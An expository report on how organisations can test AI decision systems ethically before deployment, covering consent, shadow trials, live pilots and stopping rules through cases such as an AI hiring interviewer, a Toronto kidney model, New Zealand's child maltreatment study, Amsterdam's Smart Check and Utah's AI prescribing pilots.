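A large hiring experiment shows how a right to refuse might work. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Of the eligible applicants, 40,103 were randomly assigned to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 could choose between the two. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and decided whether to offer a job.

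In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Those in the AI group were also more likely to start the job and stay for at least a month. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, gives the same counts and cautions that results from one company and one kind of job may not apply elsewhere.

The AI told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. But applicants probably did not know that they were in an experiment or that their interviewer had been chosen at random. Jabarian and Henkel call their study a natural field experiment, a term economists use for experiments whose participants do not know they are in one. An ethics committee at the University of Chicago approved the study.

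In the AI group, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Applicants had to complete an interview to go on to the next stage, a language and reasoning test. Unless the company offered them another interview, applicants who refused the AI also gave up their chance at the job.

Applicants given a choice could refuse the AI on much better terms, because they could have an ordinary interview for the same job instead. Of those who chose, 78% picked the AI. That figure may overstate their enthusiasm, because the AI itself called applicants who had not replied in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Some may have found it easier to carry on with the AI than to ask for someone else.

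In telephone interviews, recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the interviewer or got one by chance, so they could not tell from a human interview that the applicant had refused the AI. Applicants at the company's recruitment centres lacked this protection because recruiters there asked them to choose. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average, and a recruiter who noticed this could have held the choice against them.

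The same scores show why researchers should not rely on volunteers. If Jabarian and Henkel had compared only applicants who chose the AI with applicants who chose a human, they would have confused the effect of the interviewer with differences between the applicants. They avoided this by basing their main comparison on the two groups that were not given a choice.

Having a choice does not guarantee a better outcome. An applicant who asked for a human interviewer may have slightly reduced her chance of an offer. Before seeing the results, 36% of the company's recruiters expected the AI to lead to fewer offers and only 15% expected more. An honest notice would have said that nobody yet knew which interview was better for applicants.

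The benefits agency could copy much of this design. Each month it could pick 140 of the 700 applicants with held files at random and let them choose between the second check and a caseworker who rereads the file. If 22% chose the caseworker, as in the hiring experiment, the agency would have about 31 extra files to reread. It could also send caseworkers some other files at random, so that fraud investigators could not tell who had refused the check. But the other 560 applicants would have no choice, like four-fifths of the job-seekers in the hiring experiment. *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, the plan that Jabarian and Henkel registered in advance, explains that the company set those proportions. A committee could ask the agency to offer the choice to a larger share of applicants.

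### Government experiments without consent

Governments may have a right to experiment that companies lack. In *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, MacKay and Chakrabarti start by asking why a trial of a policy should need more agreement than the policy itself. Their example is a pilot in Ontario that gave some people on low incomes a guaranteed basic income. The province asked participants for their consent, though its legislature could have introduced a basic income for everyone without asking each resident.

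They argue that a government often doesn't need people's consent to test a policy on them. They reason that consent mainly protects people's right to control their own lives. A doctor needs consent to draw blood because patients have authority over their bodies. But individuals do not have the same authority over welfare policy, which a legitimate government has a right to decide. A government that changes a benefit, whether permanently or as an experiment, therefore does not violate a right that consent would protect.

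MacKay and Chakrabarti would allow an experiment without consent if the institution that runs or authorises it has authority over the policy and the data collection does not violate people's rights. For regulations, they add the condition that seeking consent must be impracticable, because consent also builds trust and gives participants extra protection when officials make mistakes. They separately allow some experiments that infringe people's rights, if the infringement is minor, the knowledge is valuable enough and consent is impracticable.

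One objection to running policy trials without consent is that citizens in a democracy have a right to a say in policy. MacKay and Chakrabarti reply that this is a right to vote and take part in debate, not a right for each person to veto a law. A second objection is that governments may impose policies to help people but not to produce knowledge. They answer that governments need knowledge to make good policy. These replies are persuasive for changes such as a new benefit rate. They are less persuasive for applicants who are not citizens and cannot vote, because these applicants have no say in the decisions the government asks them to accept.

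Unlike a basic income experiment, the trial of the second check leaves people's legal entitlements unchanged but affects how accurately the agency pays them. The legislature's right to set benefits does not give an agency the right to withhold them by mistake. If the law requires payment within 30 days and the check delays some valid claims past that limit, the agency cannot defend the delay as an exercise of its authority.

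A defender could reply that every procedure makes mistakes, and that the law gives agencies some freedom to choose among them. This seems right as long as the trial stays within legal deadlines and applicants keep their right to appeal. MacKay and Chakrabarti suggest a useful test: an agency that lacks the authority to adopt a policy probably cannot impose it as an experiment either. Robodebt would have failed this test, because the government had no legal power to base debts on income averaging.

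The condition about data is easier to meet because the agency already has the application files and payment dates, so it can count wrongful holds without asking applicants for anything new. If the economist also wants to interview families about missed rent, she needs their consent to the interviews, even if the trial itself can go ahead without consent.

Consent may well be impracticable too, because using only volunteers could distort the results substantially. But the vendor cannot rely on the whole argument for proceeding without consent. MacKay (2023) argues in *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments* that the right to rule belongs to governments, and that private organisations generally have to meet stricter consent requirements. An agency may authorise the vendor to test the check on benefit files, but that does not clearly allow the vendor to use the same families' records to develop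 a product for banks.

MacKay also argues that agencies have a duty to tell affected residents about an experiment, hear their concerns and respond. So even a view that is generous to governments does not allow them to experiment in secret when they proceed without consent. In the letter announcing a hold, the agency could say that it is testing a second check that might speed up or delay payment, and explain how to ask for a caseworker instead. It should also make clear that asking for a caseworker will not count against the applicant.

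People may not know about a trial even after they have been sent a letter about it. MacKay and Chakrabarti describe an American experiment that gave 7,500 households on food benefits an extra 30 cents for every dollar they spent on certain fruits and vegetables. Officials sent several notices and specially marked payment cards, but four to six months after the households had joined, only 62% said they had heard of the program. The benefits agency could test its own notice by phoning 100 applicants in the first month and asking whether they know about the trial and how to stay out of it.

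## Shadow tests

An agency that cannot easily obtain free consent has good reason to learn as much as it can before a trial affects anyone. It can do this with a shadow test, in which the new system runs on live cases but the people deciding them do not see its output. Hospitals often call this a silent trial.

### Live data and hidden output

The first step is to connect the system to the data it would receive in normal use. Past files are a poor substitute because they may contain information that nobody had at the time. Suppose one of the benefits agency's old files includes an employer's letter that arrived two weeks after the AI held the payment. A second check that reads the letter will do better than it could have done on the day of the hold.

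Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that makes this connection for pathology departments. It checks for new cases on a schedule, sends each slide to the AI, stores the result and logs any failures. Three institutions have used it to test a model that predicts from an ordinary tissue slide whether a tumour has a particular genetic mutation. The logs can show how many eligible cases the software found, how often it failed and how long each result took. The benefits agency would want the same figures, since a correct release is of little help to the applicant if it takes nine days.

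A model can fail badly at this stage, as Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial*. They worked at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with infants who had hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases clear up without treatment, but some infants have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually monitor these children with ultrasound for several years, and sometimes order tests that involve radiation, needles and a catheter. Their model predicts from an early ultrasound which infants will need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on past data.

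From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients' scans. The doctors could not see the predictions and treated the infants as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the cut-off the team had chosen, the model flagged all 523 kidney scans, including 387 that showed no obstruction.

The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and had more obstructions on the right side, but giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main problem was the file format, because the model was trained on JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

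The earlier test on past data could not have found this fault, because the researchers had picked the test images at random from the same collection as the training images. In a live trial, doctors who trusted the model might have sent many infants for painful, unnecessary tests.

Hiding the output also takes planning. In Toronto, people outside the clinical team recorded the predictions. The benefits agency could store the second check's output in a database that caseworkers and investigators cannot open, and log everyone who does open it. If investigators learned which files the check would release, they might treat those files more leniently, and the check would then seem to match their independent judgment more often than it does.

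### The reference answer

Researchers also need a reference answer, which they treat as correct when they score the system. They should choose it before they see the system's output, or they may be tempted to pick the answer that makes the system look best.

Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences. A model could therefore predict surgery perfectly and still repeat a surgeon's habit of operating too often.

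For some predictions, the records contain no good answer to check them against. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for testing a model in the same hospital's 42-bed intensive care unit. The model estimates the risk that a child's condition will get worse. Its developers trained it on cardiac arrests, but children can deteriorate in many other ways. And if a doctor spots trouble early and prevents an arrest, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

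Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore planned to use clinicians' judgement as the reference. The evaluators are medical trainees who work in the unit but are not responsible for patients' care while they take part in the study. A trainee goes to the bedside, scans a code that identifies the patient and enters her own estimate of the risk. A tablet shows her the model's estimates over time only after she has entered her own. She then drags the model's latest estimate to the level she thinks is right, and can write down her reasons.

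The trainee gives her first estimate before she sees the model's prediction, so the prediction cannot influence it. Comparing that estimate with her later one shows how far the prediction changed her mind. The study was to run for six months, cover up to 1,200 patients, and compare the model's performance by age group and by the patient's first language.

The benefits agency could work in a similar order. Two senior caseworkers would reread a random sample of held files without knowing what the check or the investigator had concluded, and record whether each hold was justified. A third would decide any case on which they disagreed. This would cost more than relying on investigators' findings, but those findings may contain the same mistakes the check is supposed to catch.

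### Subgroups and the pass mark

After repairing the kidney model, the Toronto team retrained it on the old and new images together and ran a second shadow test on different patients. The AUC was about 0.91. The first set of patients could no longer provide a fair test of the repair because the team had used them to find and fix the fault.

The researchers set the model's cut-off to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, since a missed obstruction would be especially harmful. They then compared results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code. The model caught more than 90% of obstructions in every group. It also correctly cleared more than half of the unobstructed kidneys in every group, but in the worst group it could wrongly flag nearly half of them. Kwong and colleagues conclude that every group would benefit, but they don't explain why correctly clearing 50% of unobstructed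 kidneys is good enough.

The count of kidneys also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The original data counted 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, because the researchers treated repeat scans of the same kidney as separate cases. Researchers learn less about how the model will do on the next child from ten scans of one child than from single scans of ten children.

An organisation should decide what counts as a pass before the test begins. Otherwise its managers can look at a mediocre result and decide that it was what they wanted all along. For the second check, the agency might set these conditions for moving to a live pilot:

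- The check releases at least 40% of wrongly held files and no more than 10% of correctly held ones.
- It gives an answer within one working day for 95% of files.
- It releases at least 40% of wrongly held files that contain foreign payslips.
- If the vendor changes the program, the test starts again on new files.

These conditions also determine how many files the caseworkers must reread. If they reread 400 and find that 200 were wrongly held, a measured release rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the agency can be fairly confident that the true rate is above 40%. But if only 20 of the wrongly held files contain foreign payslips, a 50% rate for that group has a margin of about 22 points. The true rate could be below 30%, so the agency would need to reread more such files to tell whether it is above 40%.

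### What hospitals report

Published shadow tests concentrate on accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025 and found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria. These focused almost entirely on AUC and similar measures. Far fewer studies checked the system's output against what clinicians found in the patients at the time, and some did so more thoroughly than others. The articles also gave less coverage to how people would use the tools and what patients and staff thought of them.

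The review covers only published tests, so it may miss systems that hospitals tried and dropped after they failed. It still suggests that many researchers use shadow tests too narrowly. In Toronto, Kwong and colleagues also timed their software, which gave a prediction in under a minute, and surveyed families after clinic visits. Of the 44 who replied, 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

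Hospitals have had little guidance on what to test. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announced the review's publication in the journal *Nature Health*, reports that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist. An international project called CANAIRI plans to write some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, also worked on both Toronto studies.

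McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals could use silent trials to choose cut-offs, check for unfairness among their own patients, involve those patients and see whether a tool fits the way staff work. McCradden would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. The kidney model is a good argument for this, since a few months of testing revealed a fault that would have made the model useless. But hospitals could start to mistake a pass for proof that a tool helps patients.

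### What a shadow test cannot find out

A shadow test cannot show whether staff would ignore a warning, misunderstand it or trust it too much, because they never see one. The benefits agency could learn which files the second check would release, but not whether caseworkers would come to rely on it.

The plan for the intensive care unit partly addresses this problem by showing trainees the prediction after their first estimate. But a trainee who assesses one child for a study, with no responsibility for the outcome, may respond differently from a nurse who gets six alerts during a busy shift.

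Shadow tests are less informative when the safeguard is a person. An agency that wants to know whether human reviewers would catch its AI's mistakes could ask them to examine real decisions, without showing their verdicts to the staff who act on those decisions. But the reviewers would know that their verdicts had no effect, so they might override the AI more readily than they would if a manager could blame them for a mistake. They might also be more careless. The test can show whether reviewers are able to find errors, but it provides little evidence about whether they will do so in their ordinary work.

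A shadow test also cannot reveal outcomes that nobody investigated. Suppose the agency tests a new fraud model that flags 700 applications, 400 of which the old AI also held. The agency paid the other 300 without investigating, so it does not know how many were improper. If it counts them all as false alarms, the new model may look worse than it is. If it leaves them out, it has no evidence about 43% of the model's flags. The agency could have someone reread a random sample of the 300 files. But some fraud does not show up in the file, and a home visit to look for it would make the test no longer harmless to applicants.

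Even if a system is accurate in a shadow test, it may not stay accurate once it goes live. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that predictions can change the outcomes they are meant to predict. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to develop heart disease, the doctor may prescribe a drug that prevents it. The prediction then looks wrong, although acting on it may have saved the patient. When developers retrain the model on data from such patients, the new version underestimates the risk for similar people.

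Chislett and colleagues argue that hospitals generally need to keep withholding a model's scores for some patients, so that developers can update the model with data it has not influenced. Hospitals would then be hiding predictions they have good reason to believe. Doctors could still give those patients any of the usual treatments, but they would lack information that might have helped them choose. The same problem can arise in a shadow test, and it helped to end a plan to test a child abuse model in New Zealand.

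### New Zealand's newborn study

In 2012 a team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built a model to predict child abuse and neglect for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development. It used 132 pieces of information about the child, family and community from the records of families who received benefits. *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (Dare, 2013) reports an AUC of about 0.76 for the model. Among children scored in the top tenth, 48% had a confirmed finding of abuse or neglect by age five, compared with about 2% in the bottom tenth.

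Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, reviewed the ethics of the model. He concluded that the ministry could justify using the model if it followed his recommendations. These included leaving families free to refuse help and having enough staff to respond to the risks the ministry found.

In November 2014 the ministry proposed a shadow test on all children born in New Zealand in 2015, about 60,000 babies. The plan was to give each newborn a risk score, update the data every week or fortnight for two years, and then check which children had come to the authorities' attention. McLean reports in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* that the researchers also planned to compare the scores with local health boards' own lists of families who might need intensive help. This comparison was sensible because a score is of little use if it only picks out families that nurses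 already know about.

The ministry commissioned two academics to give an ethics committee differing views of the study. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, wanted the ministry to stop it. He argued that the causes of abuse centred on poverty, and that better prediction would be an "excuse for inaction". He also thought the data were poor. He noted that much abuse goes undetected, so a model that predicts official findings might only confirm what child protection workers already believed. The workers might then pay less attention to families that were better at hiding abuse or had the means to resist an investigation.

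Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work at the University of Melbourne, called the project "very compelling". He thought a score could reduce individual bias and help agencies direct scarce services to the children who needed them most. But he warned that prediction was pointless without effective help, and that targeting could lead the government to cut services for everyone else. He also advised the researchers to test different kinds of maltreatment separately, because their causes might differ.

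Pierse's point about undetected abuse is the most damaging to the study itself, because even after two years the researchers would have known only which children the authorities had noticed. His argument about poverty is more an objection to the policy, and he thought the study's scientific design was excellent.

The ethics committee never decided between the two reviews, because the ministry withdrew its application shortly after submitting it. It did so on the instructions of Anne Tolley, who had just become Minister for Social Development. She wrote on a briefing paper about the study, "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". The ministry had asked the committee to hear the application in secret, and the public did not learn of the withdrawal until July 2015.

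Tolley told the NZ Herald that she would not "stand back and watch children being abused or neglected" to complete a study. In RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), the Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, said no ethics committee in the country would accept a plan not to intervene when the risk was high.

But the ministry never intended to withhold services, as Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022) accept in *Governing by Algorithm*. They quote Dare's reply that the children "would have received exactly the same services" if there had been no study. The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* likewise states that the police and child protection staff would have continued to act on reports about children as usual.

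This is a good answer to the charge that the ministry would have left children without their usual protection, but not to the charge that it would have had a warning about a particular baby and done nothing. RNZ reports that the briefing paper itself mentioned the possibility that information about a child at very high risk might sit in the system without anyone asking for it or acting on it.

Vaithianathan, who developed the model, shared the concern. She expected some of the children to come to serious harm, and did not know how researchers would explain to the public that "we knew they were high risk at birth". She wanted the ministry to use the tool and study its effects closely. She also did not see what a study of newborns could add to a study of past data.

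She was largely right about that. The ministry could have taken children born in 2012, scored them using only the records available at their birth, and looked up what had happened to them by 2014. Past data would not have shown whether records from different agencies arrived on time and matched up, but the ministry could have tested this in a live run of a few weeks. Only the newborns' outcomes took two years to observe, and the ministry could have found similar outcomes in its archives.

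The ministry then planned a much smaller test with 20 anonymised past cases. One group of social workers would use the score and the other would not, and researchers would compare both groups' decisions with those of an expert panel. The test could show how staff respond to a score, which the newborn study could not have done, but 20 cases are too few to measure accuracy reliably. The government eventually abandoned the model and set up teams of officials from several ministries.

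### Is there a duty to act on a hidden prediction?

The newborn study's attributable risk seems very low, because the children would have faced the same danger without it. The study would have added mainly the risks of linking their families' records, such as a breach of confidentiality. But people can have a duty to prevent harm that they did not cause. For example, a researcher who sees a likely tumour on a scan should tell the patient, even if the patient would never have had the scan without the study.

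Whether the ministry had a similar duty depends on three conditions. The score must be reliable enough to add to what staff already know, help must exist that would reduce the danger, and acting on the score must do more good for the children at risk than harm to the families it flags by mistake.

A shadow test is often meant to establish whether a model is reliable. Doctors had good reason not to act on the kidney model's predictions when its shadow test began. The model flagged every scan, so if doctors had been required to act on its predictions, they would have had to send every infant for further tests.

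New Zealand's ministry knew more about its model. The researchers had built it using a group that included about a third of the country's children, which would be roughly 20,000 of 60,000 newborns. If the earlier results had held for them, about 2,000 babies would have been in the top tenth, and 960 of those (48%) would have had a confirmed finding by the age of five. That rate is about nine times the 5.4% average for all children in the country. The estimates for newborns are rough because the newborn study would have scored all babies and used additional records.

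If the ministry trusted the earlier results, it had a reason to act on high scores; otherwise, it could have checked the results further on past data before scoring any newborns. Chislett and colleagues accept a similar duty in medicine, where they say a doctor who has a sufficiently accurate risk score should take it into account. They think that withholding such scores may require patients' informed consent, and that even consent may not justify it when patients could come to harm.

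The premise about help was weaker in New Zealand. Dare worried about whether the available programmes worked and whether social services could cope with the need the model would reveal. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin suggest that the ministry might not have had the means to follow up every warning. However, the researchers planned to work with health boards that already identified families who might be offered intensive support, so some of the 2,000 could probably have received an offer.

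A warning may only cause distress when no useful help exists. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring* considers eye scans that software can also use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease or cognitive decline. It suggests that patients could opt out of receiving such uncertain results when nobody has shown that knowing them helps.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the earlier results held, about 1,040 of the 2,000 families would have had no finding of abuse or neglect by the child's fifth birthday. Offering them a nurse's visit might waste an hour or cause some embarrassment. An investigation could frighten them and mark them as suspected abusers. Dare also warned that compulsory measures might fall disproportionately on minority groups. He recommended that staff use the mildest response that would work and treat high-risk families as much like other families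 as possible.

These considerations suggest that if the earlier results held and a health board had places available, the ministry should have offered voluntary help to the families with the highest scores. It had no duty to investigate them, because a score that is wrong about half the time is not good enough evidence against a parent.

The benefits agency would find it harder to defend staying silent. Suppose its shadow test shows that the second check would release 210 files a month, 175 of which (83%) the AI had held wrongly. The agency can help these people simply by paying them. It doesn't have to trust the check, because a caseworker could reread the files. At 20 minutes each, this would take 70 hours a month, and a false alarm would take up only the caseworker's time. But once the agency rereads every file the check picks out, it is running a live pilot and should seek approval for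 one.

### Breaking silence

A shadow test also needs a rule for urgent cases before the results are in. Drug trials have a similar arrangement. Patients and researchers often do not know who is receiving which treatment, and EUPATI's *Within-trial decisions* calls revealing this unblinding. The plan for *CO-Sprout*, a trial of broccoli sprout powder for pregnant women with COVID-19, allowed early unblinding only to guide a patient's care or deal with a serious adverse event.

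Revealing a shadow test's output differs from unblinding a drug trial, because the doctor learns an unproven program's prediction rather than a fact about what the patient has taken. Someone therefore needs to examine the case independently before acting.

Researchers who study patients with severe brain injuries face a closer version of the problem when an experimental test suggests that a patient who seems unconscious is aware. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* finds a strong case for routinely telling the family and the clinical team the result, with suitable counselling, even when it is not conclusive. The main arguments against disclosure are that it could spoil the study, or give the family false hope or false despair.

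Studies of children can also combine observation with help. Growing Up in New Zealand, a University of Auckland study, has followed about 7,000 children since before they were born. Its leader, Susan Morton, told RNZ that her team has a process for bringing in services when a family seems to be at risk, and has used it. A shadow test could include a similar process, with a high score as one of the triggers.

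For the second check, the agency could agree on this procedure with the ethics committee beforehand:

1. One monitor, who takes no part in benefit decisions, can see the check's output for individual files.
2. Each day the monitor looks for files that the check would release and whose applicants face serious harm soon, for example because they have an eviction date or have already waited 30 days.
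3. A senior caseworker rereads those files without being told what the check concluded, and releases the payment if the hold was wrong.
4. The monitor records the check's original output and the caseworker's decision, and the agency reports these cases separately.

Paying an applicant early would do little damage to the test. A hold is already right or wrong when the check examines it, so the payment does not change the reference answer. The agency would lose only some information about how long people wait.

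Acting on the scores would have disrupted the newborn study much more, because its model predicted future abuse. If a nurse had offered help to the 600 babies with the highest scores and the help had worked, fewer of them would have been abused, and the model would have looked less accurate for the children most important to the study. The researchers could have reported those 600 separately, but they could not have known what would have happened to them without the offer.

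Researchers could avoid holding warnings by saving the data as it arrives and calculating the scores only when the study ends. The test would still use live data, but there would be no predictions to ignore during the study. This is reasonable for a model with as little evidence behind it as the kidney model had when it was first tested on new patients. It is harder to defend when past data already suggest that about half of the children with the highest scores will suffer abuse or neglect, because the ministry would be choosing not to find out which children have those scores.

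## Limited live pilots and rules for stopping them

A live pilot can show an organisation how its staff respond to the system, which a shadow test does not, but people can then lose money or treatment because of the system's mistakes. The organisation can limit the harm by keeping the pilot small, checking the output closely at first and deciding beforehand what would make it stop the pilot.

Amsterdam took many precautions before it piloted Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city also gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on its own data, so its successes and mistakes are unusually easy to follow.

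### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker screens the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and applicants under investigation may wait longer for their money. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

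Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model used 15 pieces of information, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score. A score above 0.56 sent the application for investigation. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had been warranted. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the training data had a much higher share of suspicious files than the model would process in use.

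The city also chose a measure of fairness, the false positive share, which is the percentage of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flags. For the first version of the model, this was 13.7% for Dutch citizens and 17.7% for other applicants, so the other applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The same model looked harsher on Dutch citizens by another common measure, the false discovery rate. Its flags were wrong 39.6% of the time for Dutch citizens and 33.3% of the time for other applicants. If real problems are more common in one group than another, an imperfect model generally cannot be fair on both measures. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It was also practical, since investigators have to examine only the flagged applications to calculate it.

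To test the model, the city ran it on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022 and had investigators look again at the ones it flagged. The new findings had no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and foreign applicants, the test showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city measured its caseworkers' errors too, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had roughly the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

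The team then tried a bias correction called reweighting, which changes how much each past case influences the model. Among files that had deserved investigation, the team gave more weight to Western applicants' files and less to non-Western applicants' files. It did the reverse for files that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look.

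Parents who cared for children full time had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap. It also widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and foreign applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still treat migrant women unfairly.

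Neither Lighthouse nor the Pulitzer Center describes Amsterdam running a second test on new applications, with no consequences for applicants, before the retrained model went live. The Toronto team that repaired its kidney model ran such a test on different patients. Amsterdam could have used applications from the second half of 2022.

### The pilot and the returning bias

The live pilot ran in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners.

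Lighthouse suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would follow from training the model on such suspicious files. The city could easily have raised it to flag fewer people. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

Some of the gap may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men (15%) and 146 women (18.3%), a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one pilot in 13. These figures are invented, and chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged a larger share of people. Still, a pilot of this size can raise a suspicion of bias without confirming it or ruling it out. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

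The city could compare the model directly with caseworkers only if both screened the same applications, and the published accounts disagree on whether they did. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so no comparison was possible. But according to Lighthouse's article with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, republished by the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time.

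The city's own description of the procedure, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, fits Lighthouse's version much better, although it describes the plan and may leave out some of what happened. Smart Check labelled every application first. An enforcement officer then checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, and a colleague investigated those that did. Applications without a flag went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them to enforcement. So a person handled every application, but only after the model had sorted them, and the description includes no separate screening by caseworkers who had not seen the label.

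The city could therefore compare the model only with caseworkers' results from earlier periods. If more women with complicated finances applied in the summer of 2023, caseworkers might also have wrongly flagged more women that summer, but the city had no way to tell. A better pilot would have had caseworkers screen all 1,600 applications without seeing the labels. Investigators would then have examined every application flagged by either the caseworker or the model, without being told which had flagged it. This would have meant more investigations for three months, but the city would have learned which method was better.

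In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. The team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The Algorithm Register lists September 2023 as the end date for Smart Check, so his decision probably prevented an extension rather than cutting the trial short. He later explained he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

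Stopping was reasonable. The city had said it would monitor bias and accuracy, but neither account mentions a threshold set in advance for stopping. With a different official in charge, the same results might have led to another year of testing. The city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to the caseworkers' screening, which it had found to be biased in its own analysis.

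### Who approved Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all three approved the project. The first two specialise in privacy, and the city was paying Deloitte. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve it.

City staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. The council persuaded staff to use fewer variables and to drop age, but it withdrew from the project after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. The Participation Council could advise on the pilot but could not block it. The elected city council had little more influence, because its members heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it.

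Soon after Smart Check ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council, on 24 January 2024, because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly, according to the city's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice does not connect the decision to Smart Check. In the meantime, the city was to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, later used Smart Check as an example of citizen participation. Its *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but does not mention that the Participation Council had called for an end to the experiment.

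### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried a different approach, in which supervision starts strict and loosens as the AI handles more patients. A state office can suspend particular rules for a company for a year, in a kind of regulatory sandbox. Its agreement with the startup Doctronic lets an AI renew prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. Deseret News (2026) describes the agreement as the first of its kind in the country.

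*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets the terms for software that renews prescriptions. Despite the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software looks up her latest prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

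In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, covering acne prescriptions, more refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI, made by Nolla Health, issues a patient's first prescription. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026). It has three stages of review, much like Doctronic's (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

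| Physicians' review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Check every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Check a sample | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

The first stage protects patients well because a doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. It provides less evidence about what will happen when doctors no longer check prescriptions first. If doctors find no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing none. For 250 patients the figure is 1.2%, and for all 1,250 in Doctronic's first two stages it is 0.24%.

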